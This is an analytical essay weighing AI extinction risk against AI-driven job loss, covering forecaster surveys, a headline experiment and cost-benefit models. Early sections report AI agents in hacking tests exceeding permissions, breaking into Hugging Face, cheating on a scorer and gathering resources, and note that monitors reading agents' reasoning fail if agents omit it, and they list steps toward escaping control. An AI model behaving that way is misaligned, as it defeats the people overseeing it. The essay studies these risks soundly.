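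The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, or about one for every six runs. This rate is useful because a single dramatic break-in can't show how often such actions happen. But the count doesn't distinguish between the reasons for them. An agent may exceed its permissions because its instructions were vague, because it was cheating, or because it has an aim it would also pursue in other settings. The tests also measured hacking skill, and an agent told to break into things is more likely to break into the wrong thing than one told to book a flight, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary office use.

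The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents and have the most serious ones investigated to find the underlying "motives" and how training produced them. Without this work, recording more incidents won't make it any clearer how to classify them.

### Distorted intelligence or superintelligence?

Acemoglu thinks these incidents reveal bad training rather than machines that are about to escape. In a Social Europe essay, he argues that companies relentlessly train their models on crude measures, such as user approval, completed tasks and test scores, and that this produces cheating, flattery and overconfidence. He calls the result "distorted intelligence". He sees the Hugging Face break-in as the failure of a powerful system without working controls, while others see an AI that wants to take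 control because it is more capable than its owners.

He writes that he knows of no compelling evidence that models will escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". That condition matters because most people who fear loss of control would also feel safer if companies trained and monitored their models well. They fear that companies don't know how to, or won't take the time.

OpenAI's findings partly support Acemoglu. The company built a version of the test that measures how readily a model attacks infrastructure, and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. It also says that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, had it been running on these tests. But OpenAI did these checks afterwards, when it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction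 would still leave seven attackers out of 700. The monitors also read the agents' written reasoning, so they work only if agents write down what they are doing.

Acemoglu suspects that the trouble comes from retraining a whole model for every new skill. Each round may add an ability but unpredictably damage the model's behaviour elsewhere. He admits that no one can be sure, because the models are so complex and opaque. If he is right, they are "a brittle house of cards" that will break down more often as people demand more of them.

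The economist Joshua Gans answered Acemoglu on Twitter and republished the exchange on 10 October as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). Gans wrote *Prediction Machines* with Ajay Agrawal, one of the organisers of *We Must Act Now*. He accepts much of Acemoglu's diagnosis, including that people always choose what a model is trained to pursue and can't specify it fully. But he points out that this is the idea behind Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Such systems are "super AND distorted", he writes, and AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about that combination.

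Gans is right about the logic. How dangerous a machine is when it pursues a bad measure depends on how capable it is, and showing that its aims are distorted doesn't establish its capability. The July agents provide some evidence for each economist's view. They were completely wrong about the scorer, got in one another's way and gained no marks, which looks like a house of cards. But they also found unknown flaws in several companies' software and used them within days. Acemoglu's view would be reassuring only if the distortion made models less capable in general, but so far models have become more capable while still cheating.

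Acemoglu also objects that people confuse goal-driven behaviour with intelligence, since even plants and insects pursue goals. He may be right about the word, but the case for catastrophe doesn't depend on whether AI counts as intelligent. Goal-driven behaviour can do damage without intelligence in his sense, as when a swarm of locusts destroys a harvest.

The two men disagree more sharply about what to do. Acemoglu wants models with simpler measures and narrow purposes, such as one that does only legal work. ExploitGym is an awkward case for him because it was already a narrow task with a simple measure, and the agents were supposed to be isolated. A stronger reason for his proposal is that a model trained only in law would have been bad at breaking into servers. Gans calls such restrictions "walls on use" and thinks they would slow discovery and limit experiments to a few people. He would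 rather deal with AI's faults as they appear, as societies do with people's faults, though he adds that strict rules might have ruled out his own start-up. His approach works for any failure that leaves people able to respond. LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagreed about whether every failure would.

Acemoglu also asks whose objectives AI should follow, a problem that better steering would not solve. He says the people who run AI companies have quite different interests from American workers. An AI that perfectly obeyed an employer who wanted to cut wages would be under control but still bad for the staff. Yet he says this problem should be kept separate from that of rogue superintelligence, which he calls "more urgent".

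### The steps between a break-in and extinction

No one died in July, and Hugging Face is still running. For an AI system to go from this kind of incident to killing everyone, at least five further things would have to happen:

1. The system would need an aim that goes beyond the task it has been given. The July agents wanted to pass a test, although the notes they left behind let other agents continue their work.
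2. It would have to keep running when its operators wanted it to stop, for example by copying itself to computers they do not control. OpenAI's account of the incident mentions no agent that did this.
3. It would have to hold out against people who knew about it and were trying to stop it. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the agents took this for a technical fault and waited for the service to return.
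4. It would need a way to kill billions of people, such as a weapon or control over what they need to live. Stolen passwords are a long way from that.
5. Governments, companies and any AI systems working for them would have to fail to respond in time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by a large international group of experts, similarly finds that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, which it describes as a situation with no clear way to regain control. But it also finds that they are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The report came out in February, five months before the break-in.

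In August, OpenAI wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", but it was describing something that people could still end, and did. The July incident counts against the February report in one respect, because it showed that agents could work together for days without anyone noticing. It does not change the assessment of most of the other steps.

Estimates of the chance of extinction depend heavily on the probability given to each of these five steps. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). With 50 per cent for each step it is about 3 per cent, and with 20 per cent it is about 0.03 per cent. The fourfold difference between 80 and 20 per cent at each step therefore becomes a difference of about a thousandfold in the final estimate.

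The calculation can also mislead, because splitting any disaster into more steps and giving each one a middling probability can make it look unlikely. The steps also depend on one another. An AI that could outwit everyone trying to stop it would probably find a weapon too, so the fourth step should get a much higher probability once the third has happened. Some routes to catastrophe don't involve all five steps. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a weapon or a system that resists shutdown.

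### What the forecasters say

The best-known survey is by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 2023 it questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Half of those who answered the general question gave a probability of at least 5 per cent that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean was higher, at about 16 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. These answers show what researchers thought in 2023, well before agents could do what they did in July. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026.

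In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried a different method. It held a tournament in which 169 people spent months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to change one another's minds. About half were specialists in AI, nuclear war or another relevant field. The rest were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well at predicting elections, wars and similar events a year or so ahead. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38 per cent for the median superforecaster, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

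In 2023 the institute recruited a smaller panel to find out why. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical studied the subject and debated it for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent.

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI, not necessarily extinction, at about 30 per cent over the next 1,000 years, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Much of the argument was therefore about how soon AI might become dangerous. One of the findings that would have most narrowed their disagreement was evidence before 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The July agents gathered resources but did not copy themselves or avoid being shut down.

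Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. He feared that a superintelligent AI would carry out cyberattacks and acquire resources or power beyond human control. Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for alignment at Anthropic, put the probability that AI will kill all humans at about 10 per cent.

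| Who made the estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date given | 5% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried panel, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical panel, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
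| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 10% |

The figures for groups are medians. Averaging the rows, or reading them as a change in opinion over time, would be misleading because hardly any two describe the same event and the same kind of respondent. Hubinger's estimate concerns everyone dying, while the 2023 survey also counted a future in which people survive but have no say in what happens. Someone who expected AI to rule over a comfortable humanity could consistently answer 30 per cent to the survey's question and nearly zero to Hubinger's.

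### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts put differently worded questions to different researchers. One version asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another asked how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. One person could not consistently give both answers, since every case of the second kind is also a case of the first. Describing how a disaster might happen seems to have made it look more likely.

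The units in which people answer matter even more. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament, members of the public who answered in percentages put the chance of human extinction at around 5 per cent. Others saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered as "1 in" some number. Their median answer was below one in a million. Most people rarely need to distinguish one chance in a hundred from one in a million, and on a scale from 0 to 100 a small whole number is a natural way to say "unlikely". A respondent who writes 5 per cent may therefore mean only that the risk is small but not absurd.

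Questions about work have the same problem. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The answers ought to be similar, since an occupation consists of tasks, but the first group's combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 and the second group's by 2116. Because the wording of the question can be associated with a 69-year difference, anyone who quotes one of these dates in a debate about jobs should also quote the question.

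### Who gets asked, and who answers

The 2023 survey drew replies from roughly 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, and it can't show what the others think. If the average estimate was 16 per cent among those who replied and would have been 2 per cent among those who didn't, the average for the whole profession would be about 4 per cent. If the others were just as worried, it would be 16 per cent.

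Choosing people for their expertise creates a different problem, because those who already think AI might kill everyone are more likely to spend their careers studying the danger. A panel of experts on existential risk will therefore include many who were worried before they became experts. Several of the tournament's specialists had ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats such risks as a priority. Superforecasters have no such reason to be alarmed, but most of them know less about AI. Staff at AI companies know a great deal about it, but they are self-selected too. People who think the work is far too dangerous don't take the job, or leave it as Coxon did, and those who see no danger seldom go into alignment. Hubinger's 10 per cent is an informed opinion, and its main value may be in showing that someone can think the risk is that high and still keep working at an AI company.

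Forecasts of economic disruption also depend on who makes them. Economists may know too little about what AI will be able to do, while AI specialists may know too little about how slowly firms change. One recent study collected forecasts of AI's economic effects from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. An average of all 159 would depend partly on how many of each the organisers recruited, so it is better to look at the groups separately.

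Published forecasts of economic growth differ at least as widely as forecasts of extinction. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), economists and AI researchers have predicted that AI will add from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. After ten years, an extra 0.1 points a year would make the economy about 1 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and an extra 30 points would make it more than ten times as large. Anyone who leaves extinction out of a debate about work because the forecasts disagree would have to leave out growth for the same reason.

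### Why there is no track record for extinction

Governments publish output and employment figures every year, so a forecast of 30 per cent growth can soon be checked. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such questions earns some trust on the next one. Forecasters can't build that kind of record on extinction. If it happens, nobody will be left to check the forecasts, and someone who forecast a small risk by 2100 can't show before then that humanity survived, let alone that the risk was small.

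Humanity's survival would be weak evidence about whether the specialists or the superforecasters in the tournament were right about AI risk, because AI is only one case and both groups expect humanity to survive it. The outcomes of 100 separate technologies, each about as dangerous as AI, would distinguish the two estimates fairly well. If the specialists were right, about three of the technologies would be expected to cause extinction. The chance that none would is roughly 5 per cent on the specialists' estimate and about 68 per cent on the superforecasters'.

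The tournament's organisers knew this, so for some long-range forecasts they paid participants for accurately predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This method encourages participants to take the question seriously and consider other views, but it also rewards them for sharing any blind spot that the other forecasters have in common.

The obvious substitute is to check forecasts about things that have already happened. The 2022 tournament also asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent, and AI did it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more, which is some reason to distrust very low estimates of risk that assume slow progress. However, when the institute compared participants'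 accuracy on questions like this one with their estimates of existential risk, it found no clear relationship.

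## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from jobs?

Warnings of extinction may draw attention away from what AI is doing to work. Critics made this complaint in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), such warnings distract from harms the industry is already causing, including job losses. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes much the same complaint and adds that talk of doom helps AI companies attract investment. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" makes matters worse.

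The complaint is a causal claim that if people talked less about extinction, jobs would get more of some scarce resource. That resource could be individuals' worry, space in the news, money for research and campaigns, or legislatures' time. Evidence about one of these doesn't settle the others. For example, a nurse can worry about both her job and human survival, but a newspaper has only one lead story a day.

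### The argument from limited attention

*AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) is an interview with Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from more immediate threats. He says people should obviously worry about catastrophe, but he expects AI to affect jobs too, and he wants governments to encourage augmentation rather than automation. He fears that if panic about extinction takes over, nobody will be able to talk about anything else. He says most of the chief executives he meets don't know what to do with AI. If so, policy could still influence their choices, and attention lost now would matter more than attention lost in five years.

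*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 paper by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, explains how the distraction would happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a widely discussed subject attracts even more discussion. The paper concludes that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" less attention and money for present concerns, and it lists AI's effect on workers first among them. It also raises the concern that regulations designed for superintelligence would suit other problems badly, which would be harmful even if no time was lost.

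Attention is limited, but talk of extinction doesn't necessarily draw it away from jobs, because the time people spend on extinction may come from subjects unrelated to AI. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 10 hours a year on AI, 6 of them on jobs. Alarming news then leads it to spend 20 hours on AI, with 10 on extinction and 7 on jobs. Jobs have dropped from 60 per cent of its time on AI to 35 per cent, but they get an extra hour because the committee has taken time from other subjects, such as fishing quotas. If the committee had stayed at 10 hours and given 4 of them to extinction, jobs might have dropped to 4 hours.

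The distraction claim is true in the second case and false in the first, although the share of time given to jobs falls in both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar objection and finds the claim largely unsupported. It argues that even if fear of extinction leads politicians to write laws about future AI, they don't necessarily neglect present harms.

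### An experiment with headlines

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

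In each round, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a few lines of text under it. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences between the groups would come from the content and not the writing.

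Participants then rated statements about extinction, present harms and benefits. In February they rated, from 1 to 5, how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that answers to this question might mix a problem's probability with its severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, both from 1 to 10. In June they asked all three questions.

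The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on the five-point scale. If the distraction claim were true of individuals, the same headlines should have lowered concern about present harms. The table shows the differences in ratings of present harms between people who read about extinction and the control group.

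| Round | Rating of present harms | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| June | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| May | Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June | Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
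| May | Impact if they occur | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June | Impact if they occur | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if none were true.

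Six of the seven differences are increases, though only the one from February is clearly larger than chance would explain. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in May, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and is the paper's best evidence for distraction. People who had just read about the end of humanity may have found biased software or lost jobs less serious by comparison. But the fall did not recur in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The June figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so they are consistent with a fall of about 0.2 but not with one of 0.42.

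In the June round, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Job losses, bias and misinformation were among the present harms that worried them most. The effects in the table are for present harms as a group, so they might not show a shift of concern from jobs to misinformation or the reverse.

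Hoes's conclusion is more careful than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### Why editors and legislators may differ

Rating risks doesn't force participants to choose between them. A participant could give both extinction and job losses an 8, while an editor has to decide which story goes at the top of the front page. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks and asked some to sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but their published test of the distraction claim relies on the ratings.

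The experiment also does not test the social part of the argument that Richards and his colleagues made, that attention builds because people copy one another. Each participant read alone for a few minutes and answered at once. Even if five headlines have no effect on one reader, a month of them could still change what reporters pitch to their editors, what voters ask at meetings and which hearing a committee chair schedules first. By 2024 warnings of extinction had been in the news for at least a year, so nobody in the control group was new to the subject, and the experiment measured only the effect of hearing a little more about it.

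Legislators could neglect jobs even if voters didn't. A member of parliament whose constituents fear unemployment may still focus on superintelligence because party leaders and television producers keep asking about it. Voters might also lose interest in jobs while a labour committee continues to work on them, because its members and staff have no other subject.

### When messages compete

The campaign study *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, October 2025) did force people to choose between messages about AI. It tested which ones would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. There were 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected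 messages. Jobs ranked first on average and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations, and say openly that they want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They also believe that the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to do badly. But they wrote the messages themselves, and with only three for each theme, one clumsy message can greatly lower a theme's average. This happened with mental health, where one message was an odd one about AI as a therapist. The test also measured only how appealing the messages were, and didn't check whether people who saw one about extinction then cared less about jobs. It does suggest that extinction competes poorly with jobs for the public's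 attention.

The study's focus groups suggest another reason why politicians may hear little about AI and jobs. People cared deeply about their work but rarely saw a threat to it as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. If that view is common, jobs could get little political attention even if nobody mentioned extinction.

Polls give little sign that the public has stopped worrying about jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* reports that the figure was 56 per cent in April 2025, and that the share who feared for their own job rose from 21 to 30 per cent over the same period. In August 2026, shortly before Coxon resigned, job replacement was still the main fear in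 a survey described in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*.

In mid-September, Politico polled 2,064 American adults. The results in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) add up to 63 per cent who saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That same week, most respondents to the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and Americans were also concerned that AI would take jobs. Both fears were therefore widespread at the same time, but these polls can't show how worried people would have been about jobs if Coxon had said nothing.

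### News coverage, money and laws

Before 2026, extinction took up a small part of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage from six regions by the kind of risk it discussed, with some coverage counted under more than one heading. In North America, 50.9 per cent concerned societal risks, 32.9 per cent legal risks and risks to rights, and 6.7 per cent existential risks. The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that the press tended to emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks. These societal and socioeconomic categories cover more than jobs, but the figures give little support to the idea that extinction had taken over the news.

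Both analyses predate September 2026, when coverage seems to have changed a great deal. The Los Angeles Times commentary claims that almost every news website and cable show had covered the story of doom. That is an impression, and the commentary doesn't count the stories about work that the same outlets ran or dropped. Some critics object less to the subject of the coverage than to who gets to speak. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", which treats people from the industry as the authorities. Mollick is similarly surprised by how rarely workers and managers appear in stories about AI. If reporters mostly call AI researchers, they will hear little about offices and warehouses, even when extinction isn't the topic.

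Most of the evidence about money and laws comes from 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a joint warning about extinction. In July, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill on AI and workers' rights. In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks fears of superintelligence are misplaced, has said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He sees the executive order as one of many cases in which campaigners against present harms and campaigners against catastrophe benefited from each other, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

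Britain's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said they didn't mean to play down mass automation and other social risks, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. Leaving those risks to them is sensible unless they neglect the work, in which case the summit's focus was a distraction.

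Funders also kept supporting critics of AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. On 1 November, ten American foundations announced plans to spend more than $200 million on addressing present harms. However, foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so these decisions may reflect views they held before the warnings. Funding for a group that fights bias is also weak evidence of how much funding goes to research on wages.

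Google searches in 2022 and 2023 show no general trade-off between interest in existential risk and interest in AI's present harms. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), interest in copyright and AI was about 0.3 standard deviations lower than otherwise expected, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League was about 0.3 higher. Interest in most of the other present harms, campaigners and organisations showed no clear change. These correlations are weak, and a single news event can lead people to search for several subjects at once.

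### Could worry about jobs crowd out extinction?

If attention is scarce, talk of jobs could also draw it away from extinction. The Zurich experiments found that extinction headlines don't reduce concern about present harms, but that doesn't rule out an effect in the other direction. Job loss has some advantages in competing for attention, because it is familiar, statisticians publish new figures on it every month, and almost everyone knows someone it could happen to.

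The distraction claim can itself cause this kind of crowding out, because anyone who accepts it spends less time on extinction to make room for other subjects. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The British House of Lords took a similar position, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, although its committee accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

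Some people who fear extinction may also emphasise jobs for tactical reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from their test that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, because those subjects are more likely to create public demand for regulation. If safety groups take this advice, extinction will become less prominent. The researchers think this would still help to prevent catastrophe, but that depends on whether the laws people demand out of fear for their jobs would also keep AI under control.

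### Evidence that would settle the matter

To study individuals, researchers could repeat the Zurich experiment but give each participant 100 points, or a fixed sum of real money, to divide among causes that include job loss, extinction and subjects unrelated to AI. That would show whether participants who give more to extinction give less to jobs or less to other causes, such as road safety. Participants would need to discuss the headlines with one another and answer again some weeks later. Another group that read only about jobs would test whether concern about jobs reduces concern about extinction.

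Chapman University's regular survey of Americans' fears offers a cruder check. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, and AI replacing people at work was in the top 25. A later survey could show whether fear of replacement fell after September, as long as readers compared percentages rather than ranks, since a fear can drop in the ranking just because another has grown.

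Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a useful test for news coverage because it came suddenly and had nothing to do with the labour market. Suppose newspapers that covered his warning heavily went from 40 stories a month on AI and jobs to 30, while similar papers that gave it little space went from 40 to 38. The warning would then account for a loss of about eight stories a month, provided the two groups differed in no other way. Analysts would have to count the stories, not just calculate their share of coverage, for the same reason that the committee's hours mattered more than its percentages.

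In legislatures, the best evidence would be a hearing or bill on AI and work that was displaced by one on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders's September proposal to ban the development of superintelligence shows that the subject has reached Congress, but not that anyone delayed a labour bill to make room for it. Committee calendars and interviews with the staff who prepare them could show whether anyone did.

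## Can extinction and job loss be weighed on one scale?

A legislature concerned with both job loss and extinction has to decide how much to spend on each, which would be easier if it could measure them in the same unit. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) expresses the danger of extinction in dollars using the value of a statistical life, as governments do for road safety. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people. If AI is at least as dangerous, he argues, similar spending might be sensible, though he doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount.

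At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

### How much should a country spend?

Suppose everyone in a country spends *x* dollars on making AI safer, and the probability of extinction, δ, falls as *x* rises. One more dollar for safety costs each person a dollar of consumption. It also lowers δ slightly, and the value of that to each person is the fall in δ multiplied by *V*, the value of a life. People should keep adding dollars until the last one buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety:

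1 = (fall in δ from one more dollar) × *V*

Now multiply both sides by *x* and divide them by *c*, each person's consumption. Let η stand for effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The result is Jones's rule:

*x* / *c* = η × δ × (*V* / *c*)

Under Jones's rule, spending as a share of consumption equals effectiveness times risk times the value of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries cautious numbers. He sets effectiveness at 0.01, so that 1 per cent more spending cuts the risk by a ten-thousandth of its size, and takes a risk of 1 per cent over two decades. He values a life at about 180 years of consumption, with the average American consuming about $56,000 a year. The rule then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of consumption, or about $1,000 a person.

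Effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises, so Jones also solves a full model. In its baseline, the risk is 1 per cent with no spending, and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. This is much higher than 1.8 per cent of GDP mainly because effectiveness in the solution is 0.275 instead of 0.01.

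Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent.

Spending nothing is right when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones tests this approximately by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years of spending (10), and what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). Spending is worthwhile when the product is above 1, and in the baseline it is 3. The product would be 0.6 if safety measures were a fifth as effective, and 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent, so in either case the country should spend nothing.

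These figures exclude future generations. When Jones adds a future population equal to today's and values each future life at twice a present one, the baseline rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

However, the baseline is hard to reconcile with Jones's valuation of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 per cent of a year's GDP. People would pay only 60 per cent of a year's GDP to remove all the removable risk, and this programme removes two-thirds of it. The model appears to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. If so, the factor of 10 should drop out of the test, which leaves a product of 0.3, and the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. Similarly, the short rule's $1,000 is 1.8 per cent of one year's consumption, or about 0.2 per cent a year when spread over ten years.

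Spending is then justified only if the risk is higher, or safety is cheaper, than in Jones's baseline. At an initial risk of 5 per cent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the corrected product is 1.5 and spending is worthwhile again.

Safety may also be much cheaper than Jones supposes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even at $7 million a life, discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion, so the benefits exceed the cost without counting foreigners or future generations.

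In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would cut the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of Shulman and Thornley's estimate. The two calculations cover different dangers, but most of the gap comes from different guesses about how much spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their guess by asking readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours. They think it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000.

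### Job losses in the same units

Economists have much better evidence about what losing a job costs. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used American social security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next 20 years, men laid off when unemployment was below 6 per cent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings, compared with 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8 per cent. Both figures discount later losses at 5 per cent a year.

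The share of such men who lost their jobs this way was 1.9 per cent in 1980 and 5 per cent in 1983. The cumulative share from 1980 to 1985 was more than 20 per cent.

Suppose AI causes a wave of the same size, with 20 per cent of workers losing their jobs in a bad labour market. If they earned $60,000 a year, each loses 2.8 × $60,000 = $168,000. Averaged over all workers, the loss is $33,600, about a third of the $100,000 implied by a 1 per cent risk of death. The two losses are equal when the probability of extinction is $33,600 / $10 million, or 0.34 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

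| Share of workers displaced | Years of earnings each loses | Average loss per worker | Equally costly probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | $4,200 | 0.04% |
| 20% | 1.4 | $16,800 | 0.17% |
| 20% | 2.8 | $33,600 | 0.34% |
| 50% | 2.8 | $84,000 | 0.84% |
| 100%, with no earnings for 20 years | 12.5 | $750,000 | 7.5% |

The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100 is close to the break-even point for a severe wave of layoffs, while the AI specialists' 3 per cent is almost nine times the break-even point. By the superforecasters' estimate, the two dangers are roughly equal if the layoffs are certain. If the layoffs have only a 50 per cent chance of happening, the break-even probability halves to 0.17 per cent.

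The table counts only workers' lost earnings. This overstates the cost of job loss to the extent that other people gain those earnings through lower prices or higher profits, but it also leaves out other harms. Davis and von Wachter cite earlier research linking displacement to worse health, higher mortality and less schooling for the workers' children. Extra deaths belong on the same scale as extinction. If losing a job raised a worker's chance of early death by one percentage point, the cost of each lost job would rise by $100,000, and the break-even probability for the severe wave would rise from 0.34 to 0.54 per cent.

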